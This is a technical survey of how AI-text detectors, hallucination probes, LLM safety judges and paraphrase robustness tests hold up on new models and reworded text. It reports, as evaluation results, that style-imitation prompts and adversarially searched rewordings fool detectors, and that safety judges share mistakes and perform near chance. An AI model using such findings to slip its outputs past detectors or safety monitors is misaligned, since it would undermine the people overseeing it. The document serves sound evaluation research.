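Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages. Epoch AI first showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on any subject. It then summarised the topic of that piece in a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and had the same model write a second piece from this prompt alone. With 99 authors and three models, this produced 297 pairs of passages, each pair on the same topic.

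Epoch AI removed titles and headings, which could have revealed the passages' sources. GPT-5.5 often wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its passages short at the end of a sentence. It also removed the last sentences of other passages, so that an abrupt ending wouldn't mark a text as GPT-5.5's.

These are the errors at each detector's default setting:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
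|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Missed with the basic prompt, out of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Missed with imitation, out of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitated fiction missed, out of 99 | 1 (1%) | 2 (2%) | 5 (5%) |
| Imitated blogs missed, out of 99 | 4 (4%) | 6 (6%) | 19 (19%) |
| Imitated scientific writing missed, out of 99 | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

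The detectors were almost perfect on passages written with the basic prompt. When the same models wrote on the same topics in the style of a particular author, the detectors missed between a tenth and almost a fifth of the passages. Xia and colleagues had found something similar with detectors they trained themselves, which did worst on text from prompts that included three human-written examples.

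Scientific writing was the hardest for all three. Epoch AI doesn't explain why, but perhaps scientific papers leave so little room for personal style that five examples are enough to copy it.

The generator that was hardest to detect varied by detector, as in the study by Pudasaini and colleagues. Pangram missed 20 of Gemini's 99 imitations and five each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. Originality.ai missed 27 of GPT-5.5's and 14 of Gemini's. The highest miss rate was 48%, for Pangram on Gemini's scientific passages, but this comes from a small sample (16 of 33 passages).

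Pangram and GPTZero can also return the verdict "Mixed", meaning that a text is partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss for AI passages, because a model had written every word of them. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai has no such verdict, so its rate stays at 18%. The lower figures apply to a teacher who would look into any essay marked "Mixed". Counting "Mixed" as a detection adds no false alarms here, since neither detector gave that verdict to a human passage.

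If the 495 passages were independent, zero errors would put the true false-positive rate below about 0.6%, but passages by the same author resemble each other, so the real limit is higher. The imitations are also only partly independent, although Epoch AI treats them as independent because each is a separate generation. Three models imitated each author from the same five passages, so one author whose style confuses detectors could account for three misses.

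### Prompts and models compared

A new prompt to a known model can raise a detector's miss rate as much as a new model can. Imitation prompts raised miss rates by 10 to 18 percentage points, comparable to the increases from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among the detectors that failed on them. A test that gives every new model the same plain instruction therefore covers only some of the ways people will use those models.

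El Attar and colleagues concluded instead that matching the model families in training and test matters more than matching the prompt. Their small experiment used posts from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They trained a detector on direct replies that GPT, Llama and Mistral models wrote to posts, then tested it on texts in which models continued a human opening. Macro F1 was 0.77 when the test covered all the available models, and 0.87 when they limited both training and test to OpenAI and Llama models. When they trained on continuations and tested on replies, the same restriction raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.85.

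But the type of prompt differed between training and test in all four cases, so the experiment shows the effect of mismatched model families and little about the effect of the prompt. Even with the families matched, the first detector scored 0.87, well below the 0.99 that detectors trained on direct replies scored on held-out replies. The new prompt and the different model versions may each account for part of that gap. Asking for a continuation instead of a reply is also a milder change than asking a model to imitate someone.

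### Why commercial detectors do better

Commercial detectors did much better on plain AI text than most academic detectors did on unseen models. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's error rates stayed low for all four generators, while Originality.ai's miss rates ranged from 10% to 40%, according to the University of Chicago's business school.

One possible reason is that the commercial detectors had already trained on text from these generators. Detector companies can add text from a new model to their training data as soon as it comes out, and can update a detector without notice, so Epoch AI's results apply only to the versions available in June 2026. Unless a company discloses its training data, outsiders can't tell whether its detector generalised to GPT-5.5 or trained on it. This hardly matters to customers as long as the updates keep coming, but it makes the results weak evidence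 of how well the detector will recognise the next model's text before an update.

The training data probably differ in other ways. Baidya and colleagues trained their detectors only on ChatGPT's answers, in a single pass through the data. Originality.ai uses a large labelled collection of human and AI writing. Pangram reports using hard-negative mining, which means repeatedly searching for human texts that its detector wrongly flags and adding them to the training data. This addresses false alarms on unfamiliar human text, a serious fault in several of the academic detectors.

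The academic detectors also had other aims. El Attar and colleagues and Pudasaini and colleagues wanted to learn which features signal AI text, not to compete with commercial products, so they restricted their detectors to features that people can understand.

The tests weren't equally hard, either. Epoch AI's passages had about 500 words, while the COLING texts averaged roughly 250. The COLING detector's errors tended to be on shorter texts, and the most common length of a wrongly flagged human text was 34 words. Researchers would have to run both kinds of detector on the same texts to separate detector quality from test difficulty. Jabarian and Imas included one free detector, but it dates from the time of GPT-2, so its poor result is weak evidence of what academic detectors could do with current training data.

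## Do judges of content hold up on other models' outputs?

Text from a new language model should reduce a content evaluator's accuracy less than an AI-text detector's, because an invented date is wrong whichever model wrote it. Some content evaluators, such as the detector that Lin and colleagues trained to find errors in peer reviews, keep nearly all their accuracy on other models' outputs. Others fail badly, but often not mainly because a different model wrote the text.

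### Invented facts in the answers of five models

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. The detectors are probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A probe usually checks the answers of the model it is attached to, but it can check another model's answer if the attached model processes that text first.

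The researchers gave the same fact-seeking prompts to five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each detail in the answers as supported or not. The researchers trained one probe per model on that model's answers and tested it on the answers of all five. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. A probe for Mistral also did about as well when trained on Llama's answers as when trained on Mistral's.

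Probes attached to larger models did better on every model's answers, and every probe did better on the answers of smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answers may include true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't tell them from false claims. If so, a new generator can be hard to check because it has learned more facts than the probe's model, even if its style is familiar.

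The main weakness is the labels, which Claude produced for all five models' answers. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A probe that had learned Claude's mistakes would still score well on every model. For example, the researchers counted a detail as invented if Claude found too little information about it, so a probe could raise its score by flagging anything obscure. The small gaps between models are good evidence that the probes transfer, but their true accuracy may differ from the reported scores.

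### A classifier of human fiction on AI stories

The classifier in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* had a harder test, because it had trained only on human writing. It sorts sentences by how they present space, for example as a place that a character moves through or as a source of atmosphere. These are its accuracies on the 600 hand-labelled sentences from AI stories:

| Generator | English | German |
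|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Each figure comes from 75 sentences, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Only the German result for Mistral clearly stands out, and Mistral's malformed sentences explain much of it.

The classifier's overall accuracy was 78.0%. The two annotators initially agreed on 79.2% of the sentences, and the researchers treat this as close to the highest achievable score. That is too generous to the classifier. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and if they chose one of the two original labels each time, their initial labels matched the final ones about 90% of the time on average.

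The classifier's errors could also exaggerate the study's main finding that language models write more atmospheric sentences than human authors do. In English, it recognised 90% of the sentences that contain no space in human fiction, but only 55 of 90 (61%) in the AI stories. It most often put the others in the category for atmosphere.

The effect is too small to matter for GPT-4.1. The classifier made this mistake on four of 150 GPT-4.1 sentences, while the share of atmospheric sentences in GPT-4.1's English stories was 14 to 25 percentage points higher than in human fiction. The finding is less certain for Mistral, whose sentences accounted for more than half of these mistakes. A classifier can have similar overall accuracy on different generators and still bias a comparison between them, so the direction of its errors should be checked for each generator.

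### Detectors that fail on another dataset

Hallucination detectors that work on one dataset can fail on another. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that use a model's internal activations. They tuned or trained each method on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that should be based on a supplied document, and tested it on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. With LLaMA-2 7B as the language model, all five methods had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

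Much of their success on RAGTruth came from recognising which task a text belonged to. The dataset mixes three tasks, and human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts LLaMA-2 7B wrote from structured data, compared with 52% for answering questions and 46% for summarising. Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags all texts from the structured-data task and only those. Its AUROC was 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading published method, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

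A fair measure of the loss therefore starts from the scores within tasks. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in the study, scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, 0.64 to 0.69 within its tasks, and 0.51 on SQuAD. Nearly half of the apparent drop from 0.80 to 0.51 is due to the shortcut. The rest is a real failure to transfer, though the scores within tasks were already modest.

Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, found a similar drop. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether answers to questions were false, and Preiß trained detectors to predict from the model's internal layers when its verdict was wrong. The detectors' average F1 was 0.72 on held-out data from the dataset used for training and 0.43 on two other datasets. On those two, correcting the verdicts that the detectors flagged made Llama's verdicts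 less accurate on average.

F1 is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how often Llama was wrong, which varied by dataset. If Llama was wrong half the time, a detector that flagged every verdict would have an F1 of 0.67. The drop in Llama's accuracy is better evidence that the detectors failed.

Preiß also tried the method with eight language models and found that one version worked about equally well on average. But he trained a new detector for each model, which shows that the training method works for other models but not whether a finished detector does.

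### Is a new subject worse than a new generator?

One study varied the subject and the generator separately. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector on about 49,000 solutions to maths problems by GPT-4o-mini. The detector marks the tokens where a solution goes wrong. They tested it on maths and on two collections of programming tasks, with solutions by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash. The table gives its F1 for finding the wrong tokens in flawed solutions, as a percentage:

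| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (Math-500) | 64.6 | 41.4 |
| Code (Code-Elo) | 49.4 | 22.4 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | 41.3 | 27.6 |

Changing the generator from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini lowered the detector's score on maths by 23 points. Changing the subject to code lowered it by 15 or 23 points, depending on the collection, so a new subject was no worse than this new generator. But Min and colleagues report that the detector still did well on maths solutions by two other generators, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

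A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem with Gemini, because the detector did worse on both its flawed and its correct maths solutions. In correct solutions, it left 98.7% of GPT-4o-mini's tokens unflagged but only 95.9% of Gemini's. It left about 99% of the tokens in GPT-4o-mini's correct code unflagged, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss on code.

Min and colleagues then added Gemini's maths solutions, and code by both generators, to the training data. F1 on code rose sharply, for example from 22.4 to 68.2 for Gemini on Code-Elo, but F1 on Gemini's maths rose only from 41.4 to 42.5. If an unfamiliar style had been the main problem in maths, training on Gemini's solutions should have helped much more.

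Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find. Gemini was probably better at maths than GPT-4o-mini, so its errors would mostly be subtle or on difficult problems. F1 would also fall if wrong tokens made up a smaller share of Gemini's flawed solutions, even if the detector was equally good at spotting them. A tester can check whether the change of generator caused the drop by training a second detector on the new generator's text. If that detector also does badly, the text is probably hard to judge or has unreliable labels.

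A new subject doesn't always hurt performance either. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on general factual questions and tested them on held-out medical prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe's AUROC was 0.90 on the medical answers and 0.89 on the general ones. Both sets contained long answers labelled by the same procedure. But simpler probes trained only on short answers to trivia questions had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

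These results suggest that a change of subject matters less than the other changes that usually come with it. RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in their tasks, the form of their answers and how often hallucinations occur. Obeso and colleagues kept most of these the same when they moved to medicine, and performance did not drop. Showing that a judge works on another dataset is only weak evidence that it works on another model, and vice versa.

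### An audit of safety judges

Researchers who study whether chatbots comply with harmful requests often use LLM judges to decide whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with human labels. The answers came from two Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B.

People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. For the main comparison, they selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, 2,746 in total. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to the 50% that guessing would give.

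A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers had prompted Llama. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. For harmful requests in their original wording, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

But the sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered the answers this way to save money, since most answers were refusals or otherwise clearly harmless.

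An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 9,000 harmless answers. The first judge wrongly flags 450 of them. A second judge wrongly flags 225 of those 450, because the same features mislead it, and 225 of the other 8,550. The second judge's false-positive rate is 5% on all the harmless answers but 50% on the 450 that reached the human labellers.

The selection lowers AUROC too, since it removes the harmless answers that are easiest to rank below the harmful ones. But it could also make the judges look better, because it excludes the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, which may be the ones other judges are most likely to miss.

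The judges may therefore be much more accurate on unselected answers than the audit suggests. The audit also can't show how much of the problem comes from new generators, because it has no comparison sample of familiar text selected in the same way. But it does give good reason to distrust counts of harmful answers that rely on a judge alone, since those counts consist entirely of answers a judge has flagged.

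The paper contradicts itself about how many of the flagged answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but out of 6,642 answers those counts are 22% and 78%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, which would be impossible if 78% had a rating of 3 or higher. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged.

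### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

A common precaution is to use several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works if the judges err independently. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on 52% of the texts, and their shared verdict is right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every text and are still right only 80% of the time.

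*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement with a score based on entropy. If $p$ is the fraction of judges that call an answer harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score is 1 when all judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores 0.19. For several harmful requests in the audit, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels.

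The judges shared many of their mistakes. Three of them had an overall accuracy of 51% to 59%, but only 17% to 30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, their accuracy on those answers would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

The judges may have learned similar cues, such as alarming vocabulary, from similar training data. They may also define harm differently from the human labellers, who rated whether the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labellers' ratings, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. An error rate of 5% would mean about 140 wrong labels in the balanced sample. Every judge would tend to seem wrong on those answers, but there are too few of them to explain average accuracy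 near chance.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge can also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than they deserve. For example, a developer who used GPT models to compare answers from GPT and Claude might pick the worse chatbot.

The usual test has several models answer the same prompts and then judge the answers in pairs, with the authors hidden. Each pair should appear in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer, but a high figure doesn't necessarily show bias, since the judge may have written the better answer.

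Suppose the debating-site team has Models A and B each write an essay on 100 questions. Teachers and three models, including Model C from a third family, then choose the better essay in each pair:

| Judge | Prefers A's essay | Prefers B's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 60 | 40 |
| Model A | 75 | 25 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 |
| Model C | 70 | 30 |

Model A picks its own essay 75 times, but the teachers pick it 60 times, so A overrates itself by 15 points. Model B overrates itself by 10 points compared with the teachers, even though it looks neutral because it picks each writer equally often.

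Model A overrates its own essays by 15 points. Model C, which has no essay of its own in the comparison, also overrates A's essays, by 10 points. Most of A's bias may therefore come from a preference the two models share, perhaps for longer essays or smoother prose. Only about 5 points seem specific to A. Without Model C, the team might have attributed all 15 to self-preference.

Questions with a known answer allow a stricter test. The tester takes the cases where A's answer is wrong and B's is right, and counts how often A prefers its own. The tester also needs to compare A with another judge of similar ability, because if A doesn't know the right answer, it will repeat its mistake as a judge whether or not it favours its own style. To test whether style affects A's choice, a third model can reword both answers while keeping their content. If A's preference for its own answers then fades,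 the wording was probably part of the reason.

Some results from 2025 and 2026 show why these controls matter. In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, a GPT model used as a judge preferred GPT-4.1's debate speeches, but so did judge models from other companies. If the GPT model had been the only judge, its preference could easily have been mistaken for self-preference.

In Aperstein and Apartsin's study of course reviews, a judge from a different model family than the generator agreed slightly more with the human labels than a related judge did. Leniency in the related judge would explain this, but the independent judge may have been better at the task. The agreement figures also don't show whether the related judge's mistakes favoured the generator.

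A judge can favour its own text without recognising it. It could give higher marks to wording that it can easily predict, which would usually include its own.

Self-preference can also distort the labels researchers use to test other evaluators. In the maths tests by Min and colleagues, two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, labelled which tokens were wrong. If they were more lenient towards GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, than towards Gemini, the detector's scores for the two generators would not be comparable. Human raters gave the maths and science labels an average of 4.63 out of 5, which suggests the labels were good overall. Separate ratings of the labels for each generator would show whether they were equally good for both.

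## How is a paraphrase test built?

A paraphrase test checks whether an evaluator's verdict on a text stays the same after a rewording that shouldn't affect it. For the debating-site detector, the team would start with essays that weren't used to train it or set its threshold, such as the 200 student essays. A detector may have memorised essays from its training data, so rewording those could make it look more sensitive to wording than it is on new text. The team would then make one or more rewordings of each essay. People would check that the fallacious essays are still fallacious and the sound ones still sound, and the team would set aside any rewordings that fail. Finally, it would run the unchanged detector on the originals and rewordings at the same threshold and compare the results pair by pair.

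### Origins in software testing

When software engineers don't know a program's correct output, they can use a metamorphic test, which changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this idea to language models. Their method, CheckList, is a form of behavioural testing, which checks a program's outputs without examining its internal workings. It includes invariance tests, where the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and counts every changed verdict as a failure. When the researchers replaced place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 20.8% of the tweets.

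A paraphrase test is an invariance test with bigger changes. A detector that flags every essay would pass it, so the tester also needs small edits that do change the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make such edits for ten datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on the edited versions. In one example, changing the claim that schools should require uniforms to the claim that schools should ban them makes the point that uniforms emphasise social divisions count for the claim instead of against it.

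Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets, like other tests based on edited text, can reveal a model's faults but can't prove it has none, because nobody can try every edit.

### Kinds of rewording

| Method | What it changes | What it usually leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Individual words | Sentence structure, length and order of points |
| Restructuring | Grammar and word order | Most content words |
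| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Word choice and some grammar | Order of sentences and main points |
| Rewriting by a language model | Words, grammar and often tone | Topic and main claims |
| Repeated rewriting | More with each round | Topic, but not always the details |

Programs that paraphrase by substituting words often choose replacements that aren't synonyms, even though this sounds like the safest method. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the replacements that several methods proposed for "on". One method based on BERT suggested "below" and "after".

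A language model can reword a whole essay at once, and the tester can limit the changes through the prompt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model for five paraphrases of each test question and told it to avoid negations, which can easily reverse a meaning. A paraphrase can also change too little, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept one only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter text.

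Small changes in meaning add up when a text is rewritten repeatedly. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) had a small Qwen model rewrite human texts up to ten times, each time from the previous version. The distance in meaning from the original, on a scale where 0 means no measurable difference, rose from 0.085 to 0.134. A label that is still correct after the first rewrite therefore needs to be checked again after the last one.

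People can also write the paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 short reasoning problems and had two programs paraphrase the same problems. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in words and grammar than the machine paraphrases did, and RoBERTa was less consistent on them in three of the four datasets. A test that uses only machine paraphrases may make a detector look more robust than it is. Some of the difference may be because the people saw the whole problem, while the programs saw only the sentence to reword.

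### Checking that the label survived

A change of one word can create or remove a fallacy:

| Original | Rewording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only members can vote. Ana voted, so she is a member. | Members can vote. Ana voted, so she is a member. | Creates a fallacy |
| Crime rose after the casino opened, so the casino caused the rise. | Crime rose after the casino opened, so the casino may have caused the rise. | Removes a fallacy |

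Without "only", non-members might also be able to vote, so Ana's vote no longer proves that she is a member. The first casino sentence presents the order of events as proof of a cause, while the second presents the cause only as a possibility. A good detector should give the two versions in each pair different verdicts, but a paraphrase test that kept the old labels would count both changes as failures.

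The easiest check to run is embedding similarity. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how closely the two lists match, where 1 is a perfect match. The score mostly reflects shared topic and vocabulary, so the two casino sentences would probably score very high.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. TextFooler checks its swaps using embeddings, but it still changed a film's description from "riveting" and "romantic ride" to "baffling" and "sappy motorbike". To find stricter limits, the researchers asked people which rewordings kept the original meaning. They then set minimum similarity scores of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole passages. Wu and colleagues required only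 0.7 for some of their rewordings, although thresholds from different embedding programs aren't directly comparable.

Another check uses a model trained to recognise entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second, and a paraphrase and its original must entail each other. "The casino caused the rise" entails "the casino may have caused the rise", but the reverse isn't true, so a good two-way check would reject that rewording.

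Two-way entailment can be too strict a test for paraphrases. In a problem about whether a shopper is smiling, Srikanth and colleagues accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". The original doesn't mention a coupon, so it doesn't entail the paraphrase, but both sentences support the same conclusion. After finding automatic entailment checks too strict, the team had one of the researchers check every paraphrase by hand.

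It can also be too lenient, because two texts with the same meaning can have different correct labels. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. A paraphrase can also change the correct label when the label is authorship.

Many testers ask a language model to judge whether two versions are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues combined this with a check that each version entails the other, and human annotators agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. They used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to judge them, but the human check makes this less worrying. In *SPARTA* (2025), a judge based on Qwen3 did much worse on a sample of 310 pairs that included rewordings designed to make a model fail.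 It accepted many pairs that people rejected, and most of its mistakes were on pairs it had given the highest mark.

The share of paraphrases judged equivalent to the original also depends on the subject. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the judge and reported 98% for scientific reasoning, 93% for maths and 92% for logic. A team testing a fallacy detector should therefore check its own paraphrases rather than rely on a figure from another kind of text.

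Blind human relabelling is the best check. The labellers see one version of each text and don't know whether it is the original or how the detector classified it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy did this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 people and reviews reworded by nine programs that swap words to make a classifier fail. Each person labelled five reworded reviews and five original ones as positive or negative.

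People gave the reworded reviews the original label 72% of the time. They also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered reviews, so rewording added about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. The researchers could separate the effect of rewording from ordinary disagreement because they mixed the originals in with the reworded reviews. Agreement ranged from 55% to 88% depending on the program that reworded the reviews, so a single figure for "word substitution" would be misleading.

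Results also depend on what the labellers are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" just because most of the words match, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree". TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave TextFooler's rewordings the original label 86% of the time, nearly as often as for unaltered reviews. Both studies used film and business reviews, so many rewordings probably changed the meaning without changing whether the review was positive. A paraphrase test requires the label to stay the same, so the debating-site team should ask its teachers to look for fallacies again, under the same instructions as before.

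### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy, but it can hide most of the changed verdicts. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,126 pairs in which they had paraphrased one or both sentences. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%, although it changed its verdict on 8.0% of the pairs. Their figures imply that 52 verdicts went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy score.

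The flip rate counts all 90. If $f(x_i)$ is the verdict on original $i$ and $f(x_i')$ the verdict on its rewording, then for $n$ originals:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. When there are more than two labels, a verdict can also flip from one wrong label to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports two models that each flipped on about 19.5% of questions, while accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 points for the other.

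The change in score, usually averaged as an absolute value, measures how much paraphrasing affects the detector's output. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55, which is 20 times as large, doesn't. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) therefore reports flips for texts with original scores between 0.25 and 0.75 separately from flips for texts with more confident scores, which are more serious failures.

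A test with several rewordings of each text can also report the share of originals for which at least one of $k$ rewordings flips the verdict:

$$\text{worst-of-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1 \le j \le k}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i^{(j)})\right]$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ rewordings flips the verdict grows quickly with $k$. If each rewording has a 5% chance of flipping it, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one flip in 20 tries is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A worst-of-$k$ figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports $k$.

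Real tries aren't independent. Suppose 5% of the essays flip on every rewording and the rest never do. The average flip rate is again 5%, but so is worst-of-20. Srikanth and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of all paraphrases may always be right on four problems out of five and always wrong on the fifth, or it may be right on 80% of the paraphrases of every problem. They measure the difference by the probability that the model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong, which is 1 in the first case and $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ in the second. Most detectors will fall in between, so the team can't calculate worst-of-20 from the average flip rate and has to measure it directly.

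Overall accuracy can change little even when rewording changes the grades on many questions. Faghih and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when they took the most common grade across all wordings of each question, but 39.8% of the questions received at least two different grades.

### How much of a drop can changed labels explain?

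Suppose a detector classifies 95% of 1,000 original texts correctly. When it is run on one paraphrase of each text, its output matches the original labels 83% of the time, a drop of 12 points. Blind relabelling then shows that 5% of the paraphrases should have the opposite label.

If all 50 rewordings with changed labels are among the 170 apparent errors, the detector was right about them, so its accuracy on the rewordings is 88% and the drop is 7 points. Its accuracy would be 78%, a drop of 17 points, if all 50 are among the 830 apparent successes. The changed labels can therefore explain at most 5 points of the measured 12-point drop, and the true drop may be up to 5 points larger than measured. To remove this uncertainty, the team can correct the 50 labels and count again, or leave out both versions of those essays.

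The 5% is an estimate if the team relabels only a sample. Finding 10 changed labels among 200 rewordings is consistent with a true share of about 3% to 9%. If the true share were 9%, changed labels could explain up to three-quarters of the drop. The sample should be random, because relabelling only the flipped pairs would reveal cases where the detector was right to flip but miss those where it should have flipped and didn't.

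Paraphrasing can change an example's correct label even when people have screened the paraphrases for meaning. Verma and colleagues used a program to paraphrase sentences and kept only the paraphrases that crowd workers considered similar in meaning to the originals. When they checked the remaining 1,178 examples by hand, the label had still changed in 52 (4%). The same problem affects tests of image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that leaving out altered images that no longer clearly showed the labelled object raised a leading classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

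### Fixed and searched rewordings

A fixed rewording is one the tester makes without looking at any detector's output. The flip rate on fixed rewordings estimates how often that kind of rewording changes the verdict on that kind of text. Wu and colleagues changed reward-model inputs this way, and expect that changes aimed at a particular model would lower its accuracy further.

A search instead tries many rewordings of each essay on the detector and keeps one that changes the verdict. If it succeeds on 60% of essays, at least 60% have a rewording that fools the detector, provided the rewordings didn't change the correct labels. This is only weak evidence of how often an ordinary rewording would fool it. A low success rate also doesn't prove that the detector is robust to rewording, since a better search or more tries might succeed.

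Searching also makes label checks more important, because a search program looks for any change that flips the verdict, including one that changes the correct label. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. They also found that TextFooler had seemed better than an older program mainly because its checks were looser. With the same checks, the older program's search did slightly better. A fair comparison of two detectors on rewordings found by search likewise needs the same search, number of tries and label checks for both.

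Testers can also search for rewordings that fool one detector, then run them on another. This shows whether the two share weaknesses, and whether someone without access to the second detector could still find rewordings that fool it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, searched for altered texts that fooled three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, and kept only those that fooled all three. They added some examples written by people and had annotators check the labels. Another model, ELECTRA, averaged 93.2 on the original tests and 41.7 on the altered ones. Because the altered texts were selected for fooling other models, the drop is good evidence of shared weaknesses, but 41.7 isn't an estimate of how ELECTRA would do on ordinary rewordings.

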